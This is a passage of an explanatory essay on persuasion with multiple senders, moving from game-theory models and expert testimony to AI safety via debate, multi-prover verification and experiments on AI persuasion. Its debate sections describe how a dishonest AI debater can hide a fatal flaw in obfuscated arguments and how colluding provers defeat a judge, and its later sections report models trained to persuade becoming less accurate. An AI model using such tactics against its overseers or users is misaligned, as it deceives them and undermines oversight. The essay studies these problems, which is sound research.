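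Senders with opposite goals can also make a deal. Suppose a conviction is worth $5,000 to the prosecutor and an acquittal is worth $2,000 to the defence lawyer. The prosecutor can pay the defence lawyer $3,000 to stay quiet, and both come out ahead. If winning were worth the same amount to both, neither could profitably pay the other to give up. Ravindran and Cui's theorem covers these two lawyers only if they can't make such a deal.

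A judge who doesn't suspect the deal may do worse than if she had heard the prosecutor alone. She thinks the defence would have exposed any false accusation, so the prosecutor can accuse all 100 defendants and she will convict them all. If she thinks there is a 20% chance the lawyers have made a deal, an uncontested accusation still raises her credence in guilt to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68%, and she will still convict. She will acquit only if she thinks the chance of a deal is above 3/7, or about 43%.

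### Lies that cost something

Many real senders can lie but risk a fine or damage to their reputation. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two senders who both know the truth and want the receiver to choose different options. They face no penalty for telling the truth and a larger penalty for a bigger lie. In every equilibrium, at least one sender sometimes lies. In some equilibria the receiver still learns everything, but Vaccari considers these implausible because they require the receiver's beliefs to jump abruptly when a report changes slightly.

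In the equilibria he finds plausible, each sender sometimes tells the truth and sometimes lies. Suppose two lobbyists on opposite sides report how much better a new law would be than the old one, where a negative number means worse. Winning adds 4 to a lobbyist's payoff and a lie of size *d* subtracts *d*², so neither will tell a lie bigger than 2. If the true figure is +3, the law's opponent would report no lower than +1, which still favours the law. He can't win, so he has no reason to lie. If the true figure is +0.5, he could report as low as −1.5 and might win.

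The politician learns the truth when one option is much better, and may be misled when the choice is close. When the two senders are alike and their reports recommend different options, Vaccari's receiver follows the more extreme report. She sometimes chooses the worse option as a result, but only when the mistake does her relatively little harm.

Whether the parties can falsify evidence matters for the choice between an adversarial court, in which the two sides present the evidence, and an inquisitorial one, in which the court investigates for itself. Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that the adversarial procedure is always better when the parties can't falsify evidence. Vaccari shows that the inquisitorial procedure can be better when they can.

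### Rivals who know only their own side

The two lawyers investigate the same defendants, but competing companies often know only about their own products. In *Competition in Persuasion*, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each company can either say nothing or let every patient find out whether its drug works for her.

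| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 says nothing** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 reveals** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

The figures are the shares of all patients who buy from company 1 and company 2. Whatever the other company does, each sells more by saying nothing, because revealing its drug's failures sends patients to its rival. So neither reveals anything, although both would sell more if both did. Collusion would help patients here, since a joint venture would reveal everything. If each company could also test the other's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the senders want, only if each sender alone can reveal as much as all of them could together.

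Such results depend on their assumptions. Li and Norman's *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (2018) shows that adding senders can reduce information if any one of those assumptions fails, according to *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* by Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020). Gentzkow and Kamenica describe one way this can happen when senders take turns. A sender may withhold something he wants the receiver to know because revealing it would provoke a rival into revealing something worse.

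Adding competitors can bring out more of the truth even if each knows only about their own product. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), Au and Kawai find that senders competing for one customer reveal more as their number grows, but they all reveal everything only in the limit as that number goes to infinity.

In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026) work out exactly when two competing sellers will be honest. Each seller's goods are either good or bad, and the buyer chooses the seller whose goods seem more likely to be good. She buys nothing if both sellers' goods seem more likely bad than good, and otherwise tosses a coin if they seem equally good. Suppose all four combinations of good and bad are equally likely. If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale 3/8 of the time. If one always says "good" while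 the other stays honest, the buyer thinks the liar's goods are equally likely to be good or bad. She buys them whenever the honest seller admits that his own are bad, so the liar makes a sale half the time.

His lie hurts him when both sellers' goods are good, because it loses him the coin toss. Honesty is an equilibrium if that case is common enough. With a fair coin, it must be at least twice as likely as the case where only the first seller's goods are good, and at least twice as likely as the case where only the second's are.

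The buyer can remove the incentive to lie by announcing in advance that she will choose at random. Her probability of buying from the first seller will be her credence that only his goods are good, plus half her credence that both sellers' are. No seller can change her average credence, so none can raise his average chance of a sale by lying. But lying doesn't lower that chance either, so honesty is one equilibrium among others. The buyer must also keep her promise when she would rather break it. If she is 80% sure that the first seller's goods are good and certain that the other's are bad, she has to buy nothing one time in five.

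### A receiver who can't listen to everyone

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no sender can bury another's information under useless messages, which is a strong assumption when the receiver can process only a limited amount of information. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2020) cites an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice.

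One model suggests that limited attention can make competition work better. A doctor chooses between two drugs, and each drug's maker decides how much to reveal about it. Learning more takes the doctor more effort. If learning takes her little or no effort, the companies don't reveal everything. If it takes enough effort, they reveal as much as she would choose to learn if she controlled the information herself. She then wants to study only one drug, because learning that it is bad is a reason to prescribe the other. If the company she planned to learn from held something back, she could study its competitor's drug instead, so it gains nothing by holding back. She never wants to learn enough to be certain, so she still sometimes prescribes the worse drug.

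Gradwohl and colleagues let the receiver hear only one sender, whom she chooses. In their example, a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and two experts advise on it. Each expert has a small chance, say 10%, of being unbiased and otherwise always wants the policy. If the policymaker listens to both, then in one equilibrium the biased experts always recommend the policy. She then adopts a harmful policy whenever both are biased, so she is wrong about 40% of the time.

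Now suppose each expert must announce how his advice will depend on the facts before he learns them or knows whether he will be biased. The policymaker then picks one expert to hear. In every equilibrium, she always makes the right choice. An expert she would otherwise pass over can copy his rival's plan and correct its errors in the cases where he turns out to be unbiased. This improves the result for both him and her, so she picks him. His rival can do the same to him, so only a plan without errors is safe from being replaced. If both experts were certain to be biased, neither would want to correct any errors, and both could go on recommending every policy.

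The result depends on the policymaker being free to choose and on the experts keeping to a published plan. In *Bayesian Persuasion in the Digital Age*, the receiver knows every sender's plan but hears from one sender at random, without knowing which. A sender may reveal more or less than he would if the receiver knew the message was his.

### Competing explanations

So far, the senders have competed over evidence that the receiver knows how to interpret. They may instead agree about the evidence and offer rival explanations of it. In the example of the fund that lost money for five years and then made money for five, a competitor could truthfully tell an investor that each year was a coin toss. But if she chooses the explanation that fits the record better, she will still believe the manager's story that the fund has been bound to win since year five.

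The competitor would do better with a false story of his own. He could say that the fund's luck changes every five years, which fits the record perfectly and predicts a loss next year. His interests are directly opposed to the manager's, but he has no reason to tell the truth because the investor doesn't reward it.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition of this kind tends to cancel out the evidence. Suppose an investor has a 20% credence that a manager is skilled. In truth, a skilled manager would have a 40% chance of producing his record and an unskilled one a 10% chance, so her credence should rise to 50%. A rival tells her that the market was so strong that any manager would have produced this record. She accepts the rival's explanation because it gives the record a probability of 100%, compared with 16% under the true explanation, so her credence stays at 20%. The manager can't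 raise it with another explanation that fits equally well, since any explanation that makes the record certain also leaves her at 20%.

A competitor could also attack the way she chooses explanations. For example, he could remind her that the first manager would have had a perfect story for any record. This is true, and she can check it. But he gains from telling her only if she understands why it matters, and if she does, she would be suspicious of his stories too.

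### Choosing a second adviser

Ravindran and Cui conclude that a receiver who can add one more expert should pick the one who disagrees most with those she already has. The disagreement must be about the question she is trying to answer. Suppose a patient with a sore knee asks a surgeon whether she needs an operation. A surgeon from a competing hospital may be eager to expose the first one's mistakes, but both surgeons earn money only if she has the operation. A physiotherapist who wants to treat her instead has a reason to show her she doesn't need it, even if he and the surgeon are old friends.

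A surgeon and a physiotherapist both gain if a patient believes that her injured knee won't heal by itself. She would learn more about this from her insurer, which would have to pay for either treatment. But the insurer gains if she underestimates how bad her knee is, so she still needs to hear from the surgeon.

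## Can a weak judge settle a dispute between stronger arguers?

A patient whose surgeon and insurer disagree must decide which of them to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't rely on her own opinions about the subject and has no time to become an expert.

Many of the experts' statements are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. She can check *exoteric* statements, such as the price of an operation, but they rarely settle the dispute. She therefore has to judge the experts, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use:

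- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each
- the opinion of people who assess experts, including bodies that award qualifications
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

Goldman's experts may be biased or careless. Suppose instead that both are far more capable than the novice, and each will say whatever helps them win.

A novice who can't follow two experts' arguments can still watch how they argue. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, the novice has some reason to believe that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, which a coach can teach. Neither sign is reliable when an expert argues strategically, because someone who can invent a plausible rebuttal to anything will always seem to be winning.

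Counting experts helps only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose the novice starts with a credence of 50% and hears a "yes" from an expert who is right 80% of the time. Her credence rises to 80%, and a second such expert who reached the same view independently would raise it to 94%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first does, his agreement adds nothing. Goldman proves that his agreement also adds nothing if he follows the first only some of the time, as long as he is as likely to do so when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

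Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. The principle might fail if the followers chose their leader because he had often been right, since the novice can then learn something from their choice. But an adversary can pay people to follow him, and he can set up the institutes that award his qualifications.

An expert's interests are harder to hide. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Knowing the experts' interests helps a novice choose between them if only one has something to gain. If both do, the novice has reason to distrust both and still doesn't know which is right.

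Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can conclude that he has knowledge she lacks. But his record is evidence of his ability, not of his honesty, and a strategic expert may be accurate only until lying benefits him enough. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed", and the novice's prospects look worse when the expert is strategic.

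### Finding the disputed step

The novice can do better if she controls how the experts argue. Suppose two accountants disagree about the total of 1,048,576 receipts. A judge who spent five seconds on each receipt would need 60 days without sleep to add them up. Instead, she does the following:

1. She asks each accountant for the running total after the first 524,288 receipts.
2. If their figures differ, she keeps the first half of the receipts. If their figures match, she keeps the second half.
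3. She asks for the running total in the middle of the half she kept, and continues in the same way.

After 20 halvings, one receipt is left. The accountants agree on the running total before it but disagree on the total after it. The judge reads that receipt, does one addition and rules against anyone whose figure is wrong.

An honest accountant can't lose. All his figures are correct, so any figure the two agree on is correct, and so is his answer for the last receipt. The liar can choose which figures to falsify, but he has to falsify at least one to get a different total.

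Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this approach for computer programs in *Refereed delegation of computation*. A client with a weak computer gives the same job to several servers, and she is guaranteed to find the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if she doesn't know which one. Instead of running totals, the servers report the state of the program's memory after a given step. If the memory is too large to compare directly, they can send short fingerprints of it, but this is safe only against servers that lack the computing power to find two different memory states with the same fingerprint.

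When the judge questions a single prover, coin tosses that he can't predict protect her. Here she needs no coins because the accountants' own answers determine her next question, so an adversary gains nothing by predicting everything she will do. But she does need genuine receipts, the ability to check one step, and an honest party who has done the whole calculation.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the method to claims learned from data. It shows that a learner who can't inspect models' inner workings can assess the models much more accurately and efficiently if she can question two competing provers, one of whom is honest. Earlier results suggested that this would be hard with only one untrusted prover.

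### Competing provers and separated provers

Complexity theorists studied such contests long before anyone proposed them for AI. In 1988 Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz considered a weak verifier who consults an all-powerful source while an adversary tampers with some of the messages. They showed that she can settle any question in PSPACE without tossing coins. Feige and Joe Kilian later proved that a verifier who may toss coins can settle any PSPACE question with a single round of questions to two competing provers. If she can question each prover privately over many rounds, she can settle any question that a computer could answer in exponential time, such as which player can force a win from a given position in chess on an enlarged board.

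A second prover can also help if he is on the same side as the first, as long as the two can't communicate. Detectives use this when they question two suspects in separate rooms. Suppose two provers claim that three colours are enough to colour a map so that no neighbouring regions match. The verifier picks a random border and asks the first prover for the colours of the regions on either side. She asks the second prover for the colour of one of those regions, chosen at random. She rejects the claim if the first prover gives both regions the same colour or if the provers disagree.

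The second prover doesn't know which border the verifier picked, so his answers amount to a fixed colouring of the map. If no proper colouring exists, his colouring must have at least one border with the same colour on both sides. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover has to name two different colours, and at least one will differ from the second prover's colouring. On a map with 100 borders, she has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching them in each round, and at least a 99% chance over 1,000 rounds.

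This test fails if the provers can tell each other the judge's questions. The first can name any two different colours, and the second can repeat the one given for the region it is asked about, so they pass every time even if the map has no proper colouring.

A map with astronomically many borders would need too many rounds. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund solved this problem by making the provers encode their answers so that a false claim causes many contradictions. They proved that two separated provers can convince a weak verifier of exactly the claims in NEXP, whose proofs can be exponentially long, a result known as MIP = NEXP. The provers may plan their lies together beforehand but may not communicate once the questions begin. If they share every question, they act as a single prover, and the verifier can settle only questions in PSPACE.

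A judge can use competing provers even if each hears everything the other says, as long as at least one of them is honest. If both might lie, the judge needs separated provers, who cannot communicate with each other.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each side tries only to win.

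"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for an answer is a tree of arguments and replies that is far too large to read, and the debate follows only one branch. If both debaters are strong, each has steered towards the branch that is best for them, so the result is evidence about the whole tree. In the same way, a beginner can learn which of two Go masters is better by watching them play and counting the score.

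The mathematical version replaces the human with a fast procedure H that decides who wins. In a debate of two statements, Alice can win on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has a statement x for which H rules in her favour whatever Bob's reply y is. If only Alice speaks, a judge can settle the questions in NP. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE.

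Irving and colleagues hope that honesty will be the winning strategy in debate, whereas refereed computation simply assumes that one party is honest. Their hope depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. They also point out that debate needs some evidence that the debaters can't fake. For example, two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

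A judge may need to read very little of a long debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits she has to read. Suppose a calculation consists of 1,048,576 yes-or-no operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify that operation, then its result and two inputs, 23 bits in all.

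Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for everything debate can efficiently decide. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They also show that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, she can't do much better, even if she reads at random. But their debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake if she made one.

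### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests of debate with human judges and debaters. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution.

Their example concerns prime numbers. Suppose N is a 600-digit number that someone made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test can prove that N isn't prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

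The dishonest debater claims that N is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. She splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Her opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one, so he has to guess. After ten halvings, the chance that the remaining range contains a factor is only 1 in 1,024, and it takes nearly 1,000 halvings to reach a single number. The judge then checks that number, finds that it doesn't divide N, and rules for the dishonest debater.

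The honest debater could solve the problem in this case by showing the judge the quick test, but other disputes may have no such test. The judge also can't reject an argument just because an opponent says it must contain a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest opponent would say the same about sound arguments.

The honest accountant doesn't have this problem because he added up all the receipts himself and knows every running total, but the honest debater couldn't possibly try every factor of N. The PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, some lies are easy to tell and very hard to refute, contrary to the central claim of Irving and colleagues.

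### Giving the honest side a task it can do

One solution is to require arguments that an honest debater has enough computing power to check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side can win using a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The method also covers AI systems that behave partly at random, which the original protocol for checking a simulation couldn't handle.

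This guarantee requires the debater who makes a claim to write out the whole argument in a form a human could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long for an AI to produce even if the AI's own reasoning is short. Debaters would then have to break the claim into parts and explore only some of them, which would bring back the original problem.

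*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability rather than having to say which is false. Alice must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice claims that N is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Bob knows that N has a factor below its square root but has no idea where, so he gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range and says that 10% is too high, she will be right nine times in ten. Her score depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains 0.1 each time she is right and loses 0.9 each time she is wrong, which averages to zero. To gain on average, she would have to know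 more than Bob about where the flaw in her argument is.

In a full debate, Alice breaks the claim she picked into still smaller ones, and this continues until the claims are simple enough for the judge to decide. At each level, the rules compare Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply. They compare his estimate with the judge's verdict only at the last level.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from profiting on average, using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win whatever Bob does, but only if she can correctly answer every smaller claim her argument relies on and the argument is *stable*, meaning small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing whenever each part has a probability of at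 most ε of being wrong.

| Argument | ρ | Largest chance of a changed conclusion if each part has a 5% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of studies support a drug, and two thirds of them now do | 4 | 20% |
| A proof has ten steps, and all of them must be right | 10 | 50% |

A small ρ also reduces the computation the debate needs. Scientific and legal arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can therefore do well. A proof that fails if any step fails does badly, since Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about each step. The judge will then reject some true claims, because she can't accept them without also accepting false claims with the same structure.

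An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made this theorem false, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

Bob's task as estimator is still demanding. The bound on his computation contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts into which Alice divides each claim. This factor is 128 for two parts and about 11 billion for ten, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof also assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed first and that Bob can consult it repeatedly while he works out his estimates. A company that trains both AI systems could arrange this, but a barrister couldn't, because he can't run copies of his opponent. Bob's protection also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice might still win with a false claim on a rare but important question.

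### Rules for a listener with little time

A listener who can hear only a few of the facts may still be confused, even if the debaters know them all. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) treats the rules of a debate as something the listener can design to make the right conclusion as likely as possible. In its example, there are five aspects, each equally likely to favour either side, and the listener wants to choose the side that most of them favour.

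Suppose the question is whether to build a road, and the five aspects are cost, safety, noise, jobs and wildlife. A supporter names one aspect that favours the road, and an opponent then names one that counts against it. Neither can misrepresent an aspect, and there is no time to name any others.

If the listener simply counts arguments, she will almost always hear one on each side and have to toss a coin. She will be right about 53% of the time. She does much better if she announces in advance that only certain replies will defeat each argument:

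| The supporter says the road is good for | The opponent wins only by showing that it is bad for |
|---|---|
| Cost | Safety |
| Safety | Noise or jobs |
| Noise | Cost or jobs |
| Jobs | Wildlife |
| Wildlife | Cost or noise |

If the supporter mentions cost and the opponent replies with noise, the listener can infer that the opponent couldn't truthfully object on safety. She then knows that at least two aspects favour the road, although she has heard only one of them. The five aspects could fall in 32 ways, and under these rules she reaches the wrong conclusion in only three. She is right 91% of the time, and no other rule of this kind does better.

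Glazer and Rubinstein observe in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that people in debates often mean more than they literally say. An arguer who answers a different point from the one his opponent raised may be revealing that he has no answer to it. This may justify these rules, though a spectator might think them unfair because a true objection about noise can lose to a true point about cost.

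The listener can draw these inferences only if both speakers know the facts and the rules and want to win. If the opponent secretly wants the road, he can object to the noise and lose on purpose. The listener will then conclude safety favours the road when it may not.

### When both parties are dishonest

The two accountants can deceive the judge by agreeing on a false total, because she then has no disagreement to trace and accepts their figure without reading any receipts.

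She can also be wrong when they disagree. Suppose the true total is $1,000,000. Both accountants overstate the first receipt by $20,000, and one of them also overstates the last by $30,000. The halvings lead her to the last receipt, where she catches the $30,000 lie and accepts a total of $1,020,000. She has proved only that the loser was wrong. The same thing can happen without dishonesty if both accountants make the same mistake.

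Debate has this weakness too. Its zero-sum rules reward each side for exposing the other, but they can't stop two sides that would both rather have the judge believe something false. The other procedures account for dishonesty on every side but have other requirements.

| Procedure | Must one party be honest or want to expose the other? | May the parties talk to each other? | Does the judge need coins they can't predict? |
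|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed computation and debate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separated provers | No | Not once the questions begin | Yes |
| One prover | No | | Yes |

A judge who suspects that her two experts are colluding can treat them as a single untrusted prover. If her question is in PSPACE and they can't predict her coin tosses, they still have almost no chance of convincing her of a false claim.

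The patient can use that option only for claims she can state formally, which excludes "this operation will help your knee." If the surgeon and the insurer have agreed on the same false story, no debate rule guarantees that she will find out. She needs evidence that neither of them controls, such as the experience of earlier patients she finds herself.

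## What do experiments show about persuasion by stronger arguers?

The rules for questioning provers and refereeing debates protect a judge who follows them correctly, but people who meet a better arguer usually just listen and make up their minds. Researchers have studied what happens in these cases, often with AI systems as the better arguer.

Some experiments measure how far a conversation moves people's opinions on matters such as housing policy. These questions have no agreed answer, so a large shift shows that the persuader had influence, but not that it deceived anyone. Other experiments use questions with a known answer and count how often the judge gets it right.

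### AI systems against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 listeners in total, on whether AI systems can out-argue skilled people. In the first three, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and listeners were not told whether the persuader was human. A persuader's effect is the difference between the listeners' final ratings and those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

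| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI systems' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. This training didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

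The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Someone who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes has at most 23 seconds to check each one.

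The fourth experiment measured donations. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite that work as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, so someone who changes her rating of a policy may not act on it. The donation experiment also doesn't show how people would respond if their savings, rather than a £1 bonus, were at stake.

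Most of the change in opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### Does persuasion reduce accuracy?

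In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 AI models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

Persuasive models can be accurate, however. In the contest with the debaters, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Allen and colleagues had similarly found that false claims were no more persuasive than selected true ones.

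The listeners rarely noticed the difference in accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A company that trains a model only to persuade may therefore get a less accurate model without any complaint from the people who talk to the model.

These conversations were therefore closer to cheap talk than to verifiable disclosure. The listeners were also in a worse position than the minister in the cheap-talk example, because she knows what her engineer wants, while nobody had told them what their partner wanted.

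### Do warnings help?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label added little information, since at least 98% of people in every group recognised that they had been talking to a chatbot.

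A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The experiments tested a more general warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present only one side. Such warnings reduced the change in people's political views by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

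Both results suggest that people can use information about a speaker's motives, as the models of vigilant listeners assume. But neither experiment measured whether the warned listeners' beliefs became more accurate, and a listener who discounts every argument by half will resist bad arguments better but also learn less from good ones.

Warnings may also work less well outside politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards promoted books. Some of them received an explicit warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, but the persuasion still wasn't obvious to them. When the researchers explained afterwards what the chatbot had done, the share of people who kept a promoted book fell by about five percentage points, whether or not they had seen the warning. Shoppers choosing between unfamiliar books may have no opinion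 to defend.

A warning about motives also has to be true. An adversary who writes his own disclosure can describe himself as a neutral adviser.

### Skill or scale?

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that persuasive AI is dangerous because of its scale and who controls it, not because it is more skilled than human persuaders. McKenna relies on earlier experiments in which AI systems were about as persuasive as people, or somewhat more persuasive when they had personal information about the listener. McKenna doubts that any persuader could do much better, because people are naturally wary of being misled.

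On this view, the problem is that a few companies can produce unlimited arguments. Even if every argument is sound, these companies can decide which ones the public hears most often. A person who evaluates each argument correctly may still get a false impression of how strong each side is.

The newer results are evidence against McKenna's estimate of AI's persuasive power, at least in text conversations with strangers. They also give reason to doubt that wariness protects people well, since listeners could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. But they support the emphasis on quantity, because the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write as little as they did.

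Scale can matter more than skill even when the difference in skill is large. Suppose a campaign's canvassers hold 1,000 text conversations and its AI holds 100,000. If each AI conversation moves a person 1.9 times as far, as in the comparison with professional canvassers, the AI's total effect is 190 times as large, with a factor of 100 from scale and 1.9 from skill. This assumes that people are as willing to talk to the AI as to the canvassers, which experiments with paid participants can't show.

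### Advisers who are wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students questions, mostly in physics, probability and logic, that each had two possible answers, one of them right. After answering 30 questions alone, the students discussed five with an AI adviser that the researchers had told to defend a particular answer. The students knew that the adviser might be wrong, but they weren't allowed to look anything up, so they could check its arguments only by thinking about them.

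In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the adviser always disagreed with them and persuaded 79% to switch. It persuaded 76% when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

The students' average confidence in their answers to this question rose from 21% to 76%, but their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. By the rule Scott Alexander applies to ancient history, the adviser's arguments were not evidence either way, but the students treated them as strong evidence.

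When the students knew more, the adviser was more persuasive if it was right. On the first question, which students had usually answered with high confidence, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. These figures combine the first experiment with a second in which students never learned the right answers.

In a third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was one each student had answered correctly and with great confidence. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded in conversation.

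| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Students learned the right answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who could compare an adviser's answers with the truth learned to distrust a bad adviser. When they could not make that comparison, the adviser's record made no significant difference to their trust. This supports the theoretical result that a reasoner has trouble judging a source from its reports alone.

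But the same feedback seems to have made students easier to fool when the adviser told the truth four times and then argued for a falsehood. This is the strategy the financial adviser uses in the discussion of Sobel's theory.

The arguments themselves also mattered. On the last question, 42% of students who had a conversation switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a message stating the adviser's answer without reasons. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that students followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65%).

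### One adviser or two?

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. The assistant made mistakes, but it wasn't trying to defend a wrong answer.

Researchers who study debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask questions. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right 50% of the time, whereas she would be right 90% of the time if the consultant were. So when debate beats consultancy in these trials, it beats an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

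Debate's early successes came in settings where the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In the political experiments, where one model argued alone, methods that made it more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. Persuasive skill may help the judge when an opponent can expose errors, though the two sets of experiments measured different things.

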